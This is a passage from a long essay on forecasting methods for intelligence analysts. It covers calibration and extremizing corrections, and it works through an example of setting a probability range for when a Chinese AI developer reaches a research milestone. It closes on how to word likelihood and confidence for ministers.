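| average of the most recent fifth of forecasts | 0.125 |
| the same, giving more weight to people with good records | 0.109 |
| the same, pushed toward 0 or 1 | 0.105 |
| market price, for comparison | 0.114 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. The best forecaster could count up to 10,000 times as much as the worst. Moving the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1 added only a little, and the final lead over the market price could be due to chance.

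The case for pushing an average forecast away from 50% is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose three analysts start from even odds, and each finds a different clue that takes her to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who saw all three clues could multiply the odds, getting about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%, which is underconfident. But if all three had read the same report, 70% would be right, and pushing it higher would create overconfidence.

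Dana and colleagues pushed their averages with this formula, where f is the forecast and t is the corrected one:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The formula raises the odds to the power a. With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a = 3 the analysts' 70% becomes 93%. Dana and colleagues used a = 2, based on data from an earlier year, which turns 70% into 84%.

The formula always moves forecasts away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for rare events. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and three analysts with different clues have each raised their forecast to 30%. Someone who saw all three clues would forecast about 86%, but the formula with a = 3 would lower the forecast from 30% to 7%.

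A pooled forecast should therefore move closer to 0 or 100 percent only when the forecasters have different evidence and the event's prior probability was near 50 percent. Traders in a market can see one another's prices, which may be why Dana and colleagues found that pushing the market price toward 0 or 100 percent did not make it more accurate. Analysts of Chinese AI mostly read the same test results and estimates of chip supply, so there is little reason to push their average toward either extreme.

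### Correcting the numbers afterward

An office that has scored its own forecasts can apply the same formula to them. Mandel and Barnes tried values of a from 1 to 3 on the 1,514 Canadian forecasts and found that 2.2 worked best, cutting the average deviation from perfect calibration from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Rounding the results to the nine values that the analysts were allowed to use gave a deviation of 4.6 points. But it also turned every 90% into 100%, which would give a minister no reason to prepare for those forecasts being wrong.

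Mandel and Barnes chose the correction parameter a using the same forecasts on which they tested it. This overstates the improvement only slightly, because fitting one parameter to 1,514 forecasts leaves little room for overfitting. A bigger problem is that the analysts or their readers may change. If ministers have already learned to treat this office's 75% as 90%, correcting the forecasts before they go out would lead the ministers to correct them a second time.

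The answers of the officials Friedman studied need the opposite correction. Answers of 80% to 95% imply a value of about 0.15 for *a*. Answers of 10% were less overconfident and need a milder correction, with *a* at about 0.34.

A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The Canadian correction raises the odds to 9^2.2, or about 126 to 1, which is 99%. The officials' correction lowers them to 9^0.15, or about 1.4 to 1, which is 58%. The next table shows the average Brier score each group could expect on its 90% forecasts. It assumes that 99% of the Canadian forecasts come true, as the fitted correction implies, and that 57% of the officials' forecasts do.

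| Group | Left at 90% | Changed to 99% | Changed to 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Friedman's officials | 0.354 | 0.423 | 0.245 |

Each correction improves the forecasts of the group it came from and worsens those of the other group. The officials' correction would make the Canadian score about ten times worse. Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they think likely as closer to 60% than to 90%, which suits quick hunches like those in his survey. A minister who applied this advice to a carefully reviewed estimate could discard good information.

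A small record isn't enough to estimate *a* reliably. Suppose 15 of an office's 20 forecasts at 90% came true. The best-fitting value of *a* is 0.5, which would turn future 90% forecasts into 75%. But the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 51% to 91%, and the matching values of *a* run from almost 0 to slightly above 1. The office can't tell from this record whether to discard its forecasts almost entirely or leave them unchanged.

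The formula also can't correct a forecast that is wrongly stated as certain, because 100% stays 100% for any value of a. It would not have changed any of the certain forecasts that proved wrong in the nuclear estimates of 1957–58.

### Weighing competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach structured techniques meant to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too soon. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis. She then adds up only the ratings that count against each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the lowest total ranks as most likely. Because supporting evidence doesn't count, a hypothesis that four reports strongly support and one strongly contradicts ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and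 one mild contradiction.

In a controlled test, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it, so the correct probabilities could be calculated. Half had just learned the technique and used it, and the other half worked however they liked. The analysts who used the technique were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the technique improved accuracy, even though its users were much better at judging which traits were informative.

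Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to total 100% did help, cutting the average error for the whole group from 23 points to 15. Before adjustment, the totals averaged 177% with the technique and 154% without it. Averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts cut the error further, to 9 points.

The main weakness of this test is that real evidence seldom comes as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the technique had rarely been tested, and that earlier tests had assumed perfectly accurate numerical evidence.

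Comparing explanations may still be worthwhile if the analyst puts a probability on each one. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that asking only about the chance of a weapons program made this error more likely. An analyst who had to divide 100% among centrifuges, rockets and other uses would at least have had to estimate the probability that the tubes were for rockets. The Good Judgment Project made all its forecasters divide their probabilities this way, so there was no comparison group to measure how much doing so helped.

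### Which remedies need quick feedback

Fitting a correction for overconfidence, weighting forecasters by their records and selecting the best ones all require a good number of scored forecasts. The Good Judgment Project could do all three because its questions stayed open for three or four months on average, and its organizers updated the scores whenever a question closed. An estimate made in 2026 of what a rival's AI will be able to do in 2035 cannot be scored for nine years.

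It is less clear whether training needs feedback to work. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that prompt, regular scores helped their forecasters. But people with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than newcomers, and calibration was good from the start. Earlier experiments reviewed by Kelly and Mandel also had mixed results. Showing people how their confidence compares with their success rate usually helps, but giving them only the right answers has sometimes made them underconfident.

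Methods for reducing overconfidence are probably most needed where feedback is slowest. Moore and colleagues report that the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study were more than 20 points overconfident on long-range questions in their own fields, but only about 3 points on short-range questions outside them. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of expertise, but a specialist estimating a rival's technology ten years ahead is also answering a long-range question in their own field.

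An office doesn't need to score the estimate itself to have analysts read a warning about overconfidence, average several people's forecasts, or make the probabilities add up to 100%. Analysts can also practice on questions whose answers are already known. For example, an office could ask them for 80% ranges for the dates of old foreign weapons they don't know well, and score the ranges the same afternoon. Friedman needed only about 20 minutes per class to survey officials and give each one a personal score. The experiments don't show that such practice improves a forecast for 2035. Kelly and Mandel's analysts didn't carry what they learned about ranges over to true-or-false questions about the same cities, so practice questions should at least take the same form as the real estimate.

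## Setting a probability range for a rival's AI milestone

An analyst needs an initial range before she can correct it. To estimate when China will reach an AI milestone, most people start from how far it is behind the United States. Since 2022, officials, company heads and researchers have estimated that lag at anywhere from a few weeks to three years.

### What a stated lag means

"China is six months behind" can mean that the best Chinese model now matches the best American one of six months ago, or that a Chinese model will match today's best American one in six months. The two meanings are equivalent only if the lag stays constant.

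The lag also depends on when it is measured. It drops when a Chinese company releases a strong model, then grows by a month every month until the next one. Suppose a new Chinese model matches American models from six months earlier, and its successor arrives four months later. The lag grows from six months to ten and averages eight, but the press mostly writes about it on release day, when it is shortest. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on one index soon after its release in July and ninth by mid-September.

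### How the estimates have scored

The early estimates, of two years or more, were far too long. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark results, shows that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects other people's misjudgments, including a claim that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". It mostly lists embarrassing examples, so it can't show how common the mistake was.

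In early 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave a much shorter figure of three to six months for the American lead. According to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he reasoned that DeepSeek's R1 was comparable to an OpenAI model about four months old. Alper (2025), in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, quotes him repeating the figure that June, qualified with "maybe".

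Epoch AI's index gives a rough check on both of his estimates. OpenAI's o3-mini, released at about the time of his first remark, scored 141.0. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 141.8 four months later, in late May, which is consistent with the first estimate. OpenAI's o3, one of the best American models in June, scored 146.8. Over the next six months Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released models that scored slightly lower, between 144.6 and 145.3. The second estimate was therefore probably a little too short, though the gap is within the index's margin of error.

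The most careful measurements come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its test of DeepSeek's V4 model, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability by finding the best fit to all the results, then converts it to a scale on which 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and the best American model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4 was about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

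CAISI gave DeepSeek V4's score a 95% margin of 28 points. The best American models gained about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5, so that margin equals less than a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI settled on its tests before seeing any results and included some that were not public.

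The lag also differs by subject. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February at hacking, implying lags of about six and four months. Z.ai ranked it above Claude Opus 4.6 at coding, but it scored 42% on a private CAISI programming test on which Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 notes that the American models K3 seemed to match came out seven to 49 days earlier, but doubts that the benchmarks settle the matter. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind in hacking tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5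 for the best American models. In 41 exploit tasks, it never gained full control of its target, while the American models did so in about 20. The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and they warned that their overall estimate for K3 rested on a single benchmark.

Politicians continued to give round numbers. In April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the lead might be as narrow as three to six months (China Services Info, 2026). By June, Sacks, who had left the White House, was saying six to nine months, according to Briefs Finance's *Trump's Former AI Czar Says The U.S. Is Only Months Ahead* (2026). In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at "probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In late November,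 Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put it at up to nine months.

The table scores these estimates as forecasts of when China would match the best American model of the day.

| Made | By | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| late 2022 | some experts | three years or more | too long by almost two years at least |
| spring 2024 | Tsai, Schmidt | two to three years | too long by 17 to 29 months |
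| early 2025 | Sacks | three to six months | about right |
| June 2025 | Sacks | three to six months | probably a little too short |
| April 2026 | Bessent | three to six months | right on a general ranking; not yet met on hacking by July |
| June 2026 | Sacks | six to nine months | open until March 2027 |
| October 2026 | Sullivan | about six months | open until April 2027 |

The result for Bessent is mixed. K3 ranked above every American model on the general list that dated from April, but it scored 32% on the exploit test, where GPT-5.5 had scored 41%.

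Nobody in the table gave a probability. Sullivan's "probably" leaves open whether a lag of three months, or of 12, would surprise him. The formal US assessments don't give one either, and Defense One's account of the 2026 threat assessment includes no estimate of the lag. An analyst who wants a range with a probability attached has to build it.

### Define the milestone

After Sacks's remark in June 2025, the White House clarified that he had meant AI models. It said Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Sullivan's figures for chips also depend on what he counts. He said China makes about 4% as many as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%.

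Some sources give the gap between American and Chinese AI in points or percentages rather than months. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March the best American model had 1,503 points on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. On the usual scale for such scores, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes. The gap is 2.6% of the leader's score, but that percentage means little because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it without changing any model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. An analyst can't turn such a figure into a date without knowing how fast the scores rise.

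Measuring a rival's lag in months can also mislead, because when progress speeds up, the gap in capability grows even if the lag stays the same. METR now estimates that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a country eight months behind has models that handle tasks about a fifth as long as the leader's. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would handle tasks almost half as long.

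The analyst also has to ask whether the rival wants to reach the milestone. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers were aiming for AI in manufacturing, health care and other services rather than artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a forecast for human-level AI in China needs a separate probability that anyone there will seriously try to build it.

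For a worked example, take this milestone:

> A developer based in China has publicly released an AI system that completes, without human help, at least half of a set of new AI research projects. Each project would take a skilled engineer about a month. [Named government laboratory] writes the projects and runs the tests.

Suppose that in December 2026 the analyst judges that there is an 80% chance of this happening in 18 to 36 months, between June 2028 and December 2029.

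### Choose a record and correct the width

She now needs to know how often ranges like hers contain the truth. The best record would consist of date ranges for foreign AI milestones, forecast several years ahead, on questions that someone else had chosen. No such record exists, so she has to choose among records that match it only in part.

If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, 80% of them fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the center and 55% fall within 0.755. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the truth only 55% of the time, they therefore need to be 1.28/0.755, or about 1.7, times as wide. A range of 18 to 36 months extends nine months on each side of 27. Widening that to about 15 months on each side gives a corrected range of roughly 12 to 42 months.

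The 55% is the success rate of the officials' 80% answers in Friedman's survey. The next table applies the same arithmetic to other records.

| Record | What it covers | Multiplier | Corrected range, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence reports | mostly political forecasts, under a year | none | 18–36 |
| 2025 AI survey, five benchmarks | 80% ranges, one year ahead | none | 18–36 |
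| 2025 AI survey, all seven questions | the same, with revenue and public opinion | 1.07 | 17–37 |
| 2025 AI survey, revenue and opinion only | the same | 1.4 | 15–39 |
| Friedman's officials | quick yes-or-no answers, mostly on present facts | 1.7 | 12–42 |
| Canadian analysts' quiz | 90% ranges for city populations | 2.1 | 8–46 |

The analysts in the Canadian reports were underconfident, so their record gives no reason to widen the range. Applying the correction fitted to that record would narrow the range to 21–33 months, but the correction was never meant for other agencies.

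The 1.7 multiplier comes from a bell curve, which assumes that errors are symmetric and that very large ones are rare. Both assumptions may be wrong. Errors in dates probably aren't symmetric, because a program can slip by many years but can't finish before today. If the analyst assumes instead that a program is as likely to take half the forecast time as twice the forecast time, the same record gives a range of about 14 to 46 months. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, the multiplier should be higher. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, gives a multiplier of about 2.0 and a range of about 9 to 45 months.

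The other assumption is that a rate from yes-or-no questions also applies to ranges. An 80% range can be read as a yes-or-no claim that the date will fall inside it, but the form of the question can reverse the error, as it did in Kelly and Mandel's quiz. People who are badly overconfident about quick statements on refugees and troop numbers may be better or worse at estimating when a rival will reach an AI milestone.

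The 2025 survey is the closest of these records in subject and form, but its respondents were forecasting the best AI in the world one year ahead. Forecasting one country's AI two to three years ahead is harder, so an analyst doing that should treat the survey's result as the minimum amount by which to widen her range.

The width and center of a probability range need separate corrections. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI results were much too late, but the one-year forecasts for 2025 missed in both directions. Estimates of China's lag were too long until 2024 and since then have been about right or slightly short. An analyst therefore has no standing reason to move the center of her range. She can instead test the early end by asking herself how likely the milestone is within 12 months. If she says 10% but her range starts at 18 months, her answers are inconsistent.

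### The leader's date plus the lag

She can also build the rival's date from the leader's date plus the lag. When the two are independent, their variances add.

Take a more distant milestone, such as AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Suppose the analyst expects the leader to get there in 48 months, with a standard deviation of 24, and expects a lag of eight months, with a standard deviation of seven. The rival's expected date is 56 months away, and its standard deviation is

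√(24² + 7²) = √625 = 25 months

The 80% range runs from about 24 to 88 months. Uncertainty about the leader's date accounts for 92% of the variance (576 of 625). If she learned the lag exactly, the standard deviation would fall only from 25 to 24 months, while halving her uncertainty about the leader's date would reduce it to about 14.

Who reaches the milestone first depends only on the lag, because the leader's date cancels out. The rival is first if the lag is negative.

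| Standard deviation of the lag | Standard deviation of the rival's date | Chance that the rival comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24.2 months | 0.4% |
| 7 months | 25 months | 13% |
| 14 months | 27.8 months | 28% |

Going from the top row to the bottom barely changes the rival's date and changes the chance of being overtaken about seventyfold.

This calculation assumes a standard deviation of seven months, which happens to equal Epoch AI's average lag. Lags between four and 14 months that average seven can have a standard deviation of at most √((14 − 7)(7 − 4)), or about 4.6 months. The larger figure allows for changes that did not happen in the years since 2023, such as much tighter export controls or a Chinese breakthrough in chips.

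This method lets the analyst check her first range without relying on surveys of officials. Her range of 18 to 36 months implies a standard deviation of about seven months. If the lag alone has a standard deviation of seven months, her range leaves no room for uncertainty about when the leader will reach the milestone. If the lag's standard deviation is 4.6 months, her range still allows a standard deviation of only about five months for the leader's date. Forecasters who follow AI closely have moved their dates by more than that within a year. The widened range of 12 to 42 months seems more reasonable, because it allows a standard deviation for the leader's date of about 11 months if the lag's is 4.6, and just under ten if the lag's is seven.

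The two parts may not be independent. If the leader is late because the problem is hard, the rival may also take longer to solve it, which lengthens the lag. The rival may instead use the delay to catch up, which shortens the lag. With a correlation of +0.5, the standard deviation is 28 months instead of 25, and with −0.5 it is 21.

The lag may also depend on what the leader releases. The think tank CFR reports that the leading American laboratories and the White House accuse Chinese companies of massive distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. It adds that the Chinese model Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation,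 espionage and similar channels. They argue that policymakers should ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Analysts can't answer that from the past lag, because it formed while American companies were releasing stronger models every few months. An analyst whose minister is considering a slowdown or a ban on distillation should give a separate range for each policy.

### Programs nobody can see

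Outsiders can test only public models. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, says that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the actual gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". It could be larger because developers tune models to the benchmarks they publish, as the two readings of DeepSeek V4 suggest.

The analyst can account for a hidden program by forecasting separately when China will have the capability and when it will show it. Under the widened range, a Chinese developer has a 40% chance of releasing the system within 24 months and a 69% chance within 33. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that China has a secret program running nine months ahead of its public one. The chance that China has the capability within 24 months is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 69%, or about 46%. She should report the 20% beside the result because it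 is a guess that nobody can check. It would take a very strong belief in a secret program to change the result much, and even certainty would raise it only to 69%.

A rival may reach the milestone first, so its lag can be negative. An analyst who allows only positive lags gives the rival no chance of coming first before she looks at any evidence. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, but American and Chinese models have traded the lead on the voting leaderboard several times since early 2025, according to The Next Web. Heavy reliance on distillation would be a reason to make the rival's chance of coming first small, since a company that learns from a stronger model will find it hard to pass that model by the same method.

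### Estimates that copy one another

The agreement among several sources on three to six months is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them repeat the same estimate. In January 2026 the fact-checking site PolitiFact was still citing Sacks's figure from the previous June, and TrendForce had taken it from Reuters. Sacks first based the figure on one comparison, between R1 and a single OpenAI model. Bessent gave the same numbers in April, and he may have had a separate basis for them or been repeating Sacks.

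Suppose five estimates of the lag each have a standard error of four months. If they are independent, their average has a standard error of 1.8 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has a standard error of 3.5 months, hardly better than one estimate. The analyst should trace each estimate to the comparison behind it and count the distinct comparisons.

She should also check that they concern the same thing. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this figure doesn't measure China's lag, because it leaves out closed Chinese models and counts open American ones.

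### Updating the range

A range needs to change as time passes, even without news. Suppose a year goes by and no Chinese developer has reached the milestone. Under the widened range there was a 10% chance of success in that year, which the analyst can now rule out. Her new 80% range runs from about 17 to 43 months after her original forecast, or five to 31 months from the new date. The late end has moved by one month. If she instead reissues "12 to 42 months" every December, she pushes the date back by a year each time without any evidence.

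News calls for larger changes, and it helps to decide in advance what news would count. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided. For the lag, a trigger could be a CAISI result that puts it under three months or over 12. Before the result arrives, the analyst should write down how much she would change her forecast. Otherwise it is easy to overreact, as some people did to Kimi K3 in July.

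### How much to widen

The strongest evidence for widening her range comes from the forecasts most like hers. Officials gave four full ranges for the dates of foreign nuclear tests, and all four missed, by one to seven years. Estimates of China's lag were wrong by well over a year as recently as 2024. Splitting the date into two parts also showed that a range of 18 to 36 months allows too little uncertainty about the leader.

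The evidence against widening comes from the 2025 survey, which produced the only scored set of 80% ranges for AI. Its respondents' ranges needed almost no widening on benchmarks. The interval score also penalizes unnecessary widening. The table shows the expected score for each range, in months (lower is better), depending on whom the analyst resembles.

| Range | If her ranges are already calibrated | If they hold the truth only 55% of the time |
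|---|---|---|
| 18–36 months | 25 | 49 |
| 12–42 months | 31 | 42 |

She loses about seven points if she widens her range when she shouldn't, and about the same if she doesn't widen it when she should. So she should use the full correction only if she thinks there is at least about a 50% chance that she is as overconfident as Friedman's officials. If she can't tell which group she belongs to and gives each a 50% chance, the range with an 80% chance of containing the date is about 15 to 39 months. An office without its own record could reasonably start with that range.

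Critics of wide ranges argue that policymakers can misread them. A minister told that a milestone will arrive between December 2027 and June 2030 may conclude that the analysts know nothing, or that the government need not act before 2029. A minister who wants more money for defense may treat December 2027 as the forecast, as officials in the 1950s did with ceilings on Soviet missile numbers. Analysts can reduce both problems by giving the probability that the milestone will arrive by each date.

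| Within | Original range | Widened range |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2% | 10% |
| 24 months | 33% | 40% |
| 36 months | 90% | 78% |

The choice between the ranges hardly matters for a defense that takes two years to build, because under either one there is more than a 30% chance that it will come too late. It matters more for an emergency plan that must work within a year. Under the wide range, the danger is about six times as likely, and a minister who would ignore a 2% chance might pay for a plan at 10%. A wide range would justify inaction only if the minister treated its midpoint as a deadline. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for plausible, serious crises without first agreeing on the odds.

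## Wording likelihood and confidence for decision-makers

An analyst can set a sound probability range and still mislead a minister by wording it vaguely. In early 1961, the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report gave the plan "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". President Kennedy took it as good odds and approved the invasion, which failed within days at the Bay of Pigs.

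The phrase "fair chance" appeared alongside more encouraging language. In the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, dated 3 February 1961, the Chiefs wrote that the landings "should be successful" and called the outlook for initial military success favorable. They added that ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* reports their judgment that the plan had a fair chance if significant local support appeared within two days. Suppose the Chiefs thought such support was as likely as not, and success was impossible without it. A 30% chance of success overall would then mean a 60% chance once support appeared, and a reader who missed the condition would have thought success twice as likely as it was. The Chiefs were also judging a landing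 near the town of Trinidad, which the planners later dropped for the Bay of Pigs.

The 30% figure comes from a 1979 book by the journalist Peter Wyden. If it rests on memory, hindsight may have lowered it by the 10 to 15 points that Tetlock found among experts, but an original estimate of 40% to 45% would still have been below even odds.

### What readers take the words to mean

US analysts now have the Directive 203 bands, but the bands help only if readers know and use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Canadian and British intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100% fitted each of eight phrases. The table compares the average best-fitting probability for each phrase with the American band and the band British Defence Intelligence used at the time.

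| Phrase | US band | British band | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remote chance | 1–5% | under 10% | 23% | 17% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | 31% | 28% |
| even chance | 45–55% | none | 48% | 50% |
| likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | 69% | 74% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | 83% | 83% |
| almost certainly | 95–99% | over 90% | 84% | 89% |

Analysts read the terms in the middle of the American scale roughly as intended. They read the terms at the ends as much less extreme than the official bands, and the Canadian analysts hardly distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly". The averages for "remote chance" are probably too high, because answers varied so much (a standard deviation of about 31 points) that a few analysts must have given very high numbers, perhaps by mistake. The British and American bands also differ, so a 30% chance is "unlikely" on the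 American scale but was a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

Ho and colleagues then built a new set of bands from the Canadians' answers and tested it on British analysts. The new bands contained 79% of the British analysts' answers, compared with 53% for the American bands and 56% for the British ones. Some of that gain is automatic because wider bands at the ends of the scale include more answers. The test was also small, with only 27 British analysts.

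Readers can still misinterpret probability phrases when they have a glossary. In a survey about climate reports, members of the public could consult the official conversion table as they read, but only about a quarter of their estimates fell inside the official ranges. Ho and colleagues recommend putting the number next to the word in the sentence itself. Budescu's earlier international experiment on the same reports supports this, since readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared beside the phrase.

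### What rounding costs

Many analysts object that a number such as 65% implies more precision than anyone has. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its probability band and measured how much worse the Brier score became. They used the bands for the seven Directive 203 terms, then three bands to stand for low, moderate and high confidence, then two for phrases like "we assess", which imply only that a statement is more likely true than false. The table gives the median loss.

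| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | "We assess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| trained, in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding to the official terms worsens most forecasters' Brier scores by less than 1%, which is a weaker case against the terms than critics of verbal probabilities might hope for. But this calculation assumes that the reader interprets each term exactly as intended, and misreading can do far more damage than rounding. If an analyst correctly believes an event has a 97% chance and writes "almost certain", rounding loses nothing, because 97% is the midpoint of that term's band. But a reader who takes the term to mean 84%, as the Canadian analysts did on average, can expect a Brier score of 0.046 instead of 0.029, which is 58%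 worse.

Using confidence levels in place of probabilities does much more harm, and agencies still do it. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The key judgments in their joint report used none of its probability words, so readers had little choice but to treat the confidence levels as rough probabilities.

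The forecasts in this test looked 76 days ahead on average, so they don't show how precisely anyone can estimate the probability of an event in 2030. Steps of five or ten percentage points are probably fine enough for an AI timeline. The ability to use finer steps was correlated with training, teamwork and practice, but hardly with education or numerical skill, so weak numerical skill is not a good reason for Kent's "poets" to avoid them.

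### Whether numbers mislead officials

In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood. The usual worry is that numbers look scientific and make officials too ready to act. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave two groups of officials invented proposals, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances stated in either words or numbers. Numbers made neither group readier to act. The 199 officials who read only the rescue story supported the raid less when given numbers (4.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.3) and were more willing to wait for information (4.1 against 3.1). Among the 208 officials who read three stories, numbers made no clear overall difference to support.

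Part of this caution may come from how the words were converted to numbers. The numerical version replaced "likely" with 65%, but the analysts in Ho's study put "likely" at 69% to 74%, so the officials who read words may have assumed better odds. More caution isn't always better, since it can delay a rescue until it is too late.

The same 208 officials, and 1,561 online workers, answered 35 questions, mostly about present facts, expressing their certainty in either percentages or the seven official terms. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, especially the ones who did worst. Friedman and colleagues suggest that someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95%, but on the verbal scale might choose "very likely", which reaches down to 80%.

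This is a good reason not to ask untrained people for percentages, but it does little to justify hiding trained people's percentages from a minister. Using words instead of percentages doesn't fix overconfidence, since Friedman's officials were also overconfident when they used the standard phrases.

### What confidence should tell a reader

Friedman and Zeckhauser trace the confusion of confidence with likelihood to the belief that an analyst's job is to find the one right answer. Anyone who believes this will treat "I have good evidence" and "it is probably so" as the same statement. They show that the 2007 judgment that Iran was unlikely to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb before 2013 is consistent with either a 10% or a 40% chance, each held with either low or high confidence. A minister might reasonably respond differently to each of the four combinations.

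Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that low confidence should warn the reader that more evidence could change the probability substantially. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) develops this idea and distinguishes three meanings of "confidence": how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the judgment might change with further study.

A 2007 decision shows why the distinction between likelihood and confidence matters. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because nobody had found the program's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing bomb material, so waiting carried little risk.

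The head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%. The agency's deputy director said 60%, and other analysts said 40%, according to a KUER radio report (2014). President Obama found the spread confusing, even misleading, as Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. In fall 2010 he had asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 the evidence was still circumstantial and the analysts still disagreed, but the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more and the risk that the occupants would leave was growing, so he ordered the raid.

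Officials respond to information about how much a judgment could still change. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested 223 officials with invented proposals. Where analysts largely agreed, officials' willingness to wait averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale if the judgment could still change substantially, and 4.3 if it could not.

An analyst who says how far her judgment might move can check that statement for consistency. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, an estimate of 35% is consistent with even odds that next year's estimate will be 20% or 50%.

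An analyst can replace a probability range such as "between 20% and 50%" with 35% without misleading a minister who must decide today, provided that the confidence statement explains the spread. She should keep a range of dates, however, because a minister given only "March 2029" cannot tell how likely the event is in 2028.

### One judgment, written twice

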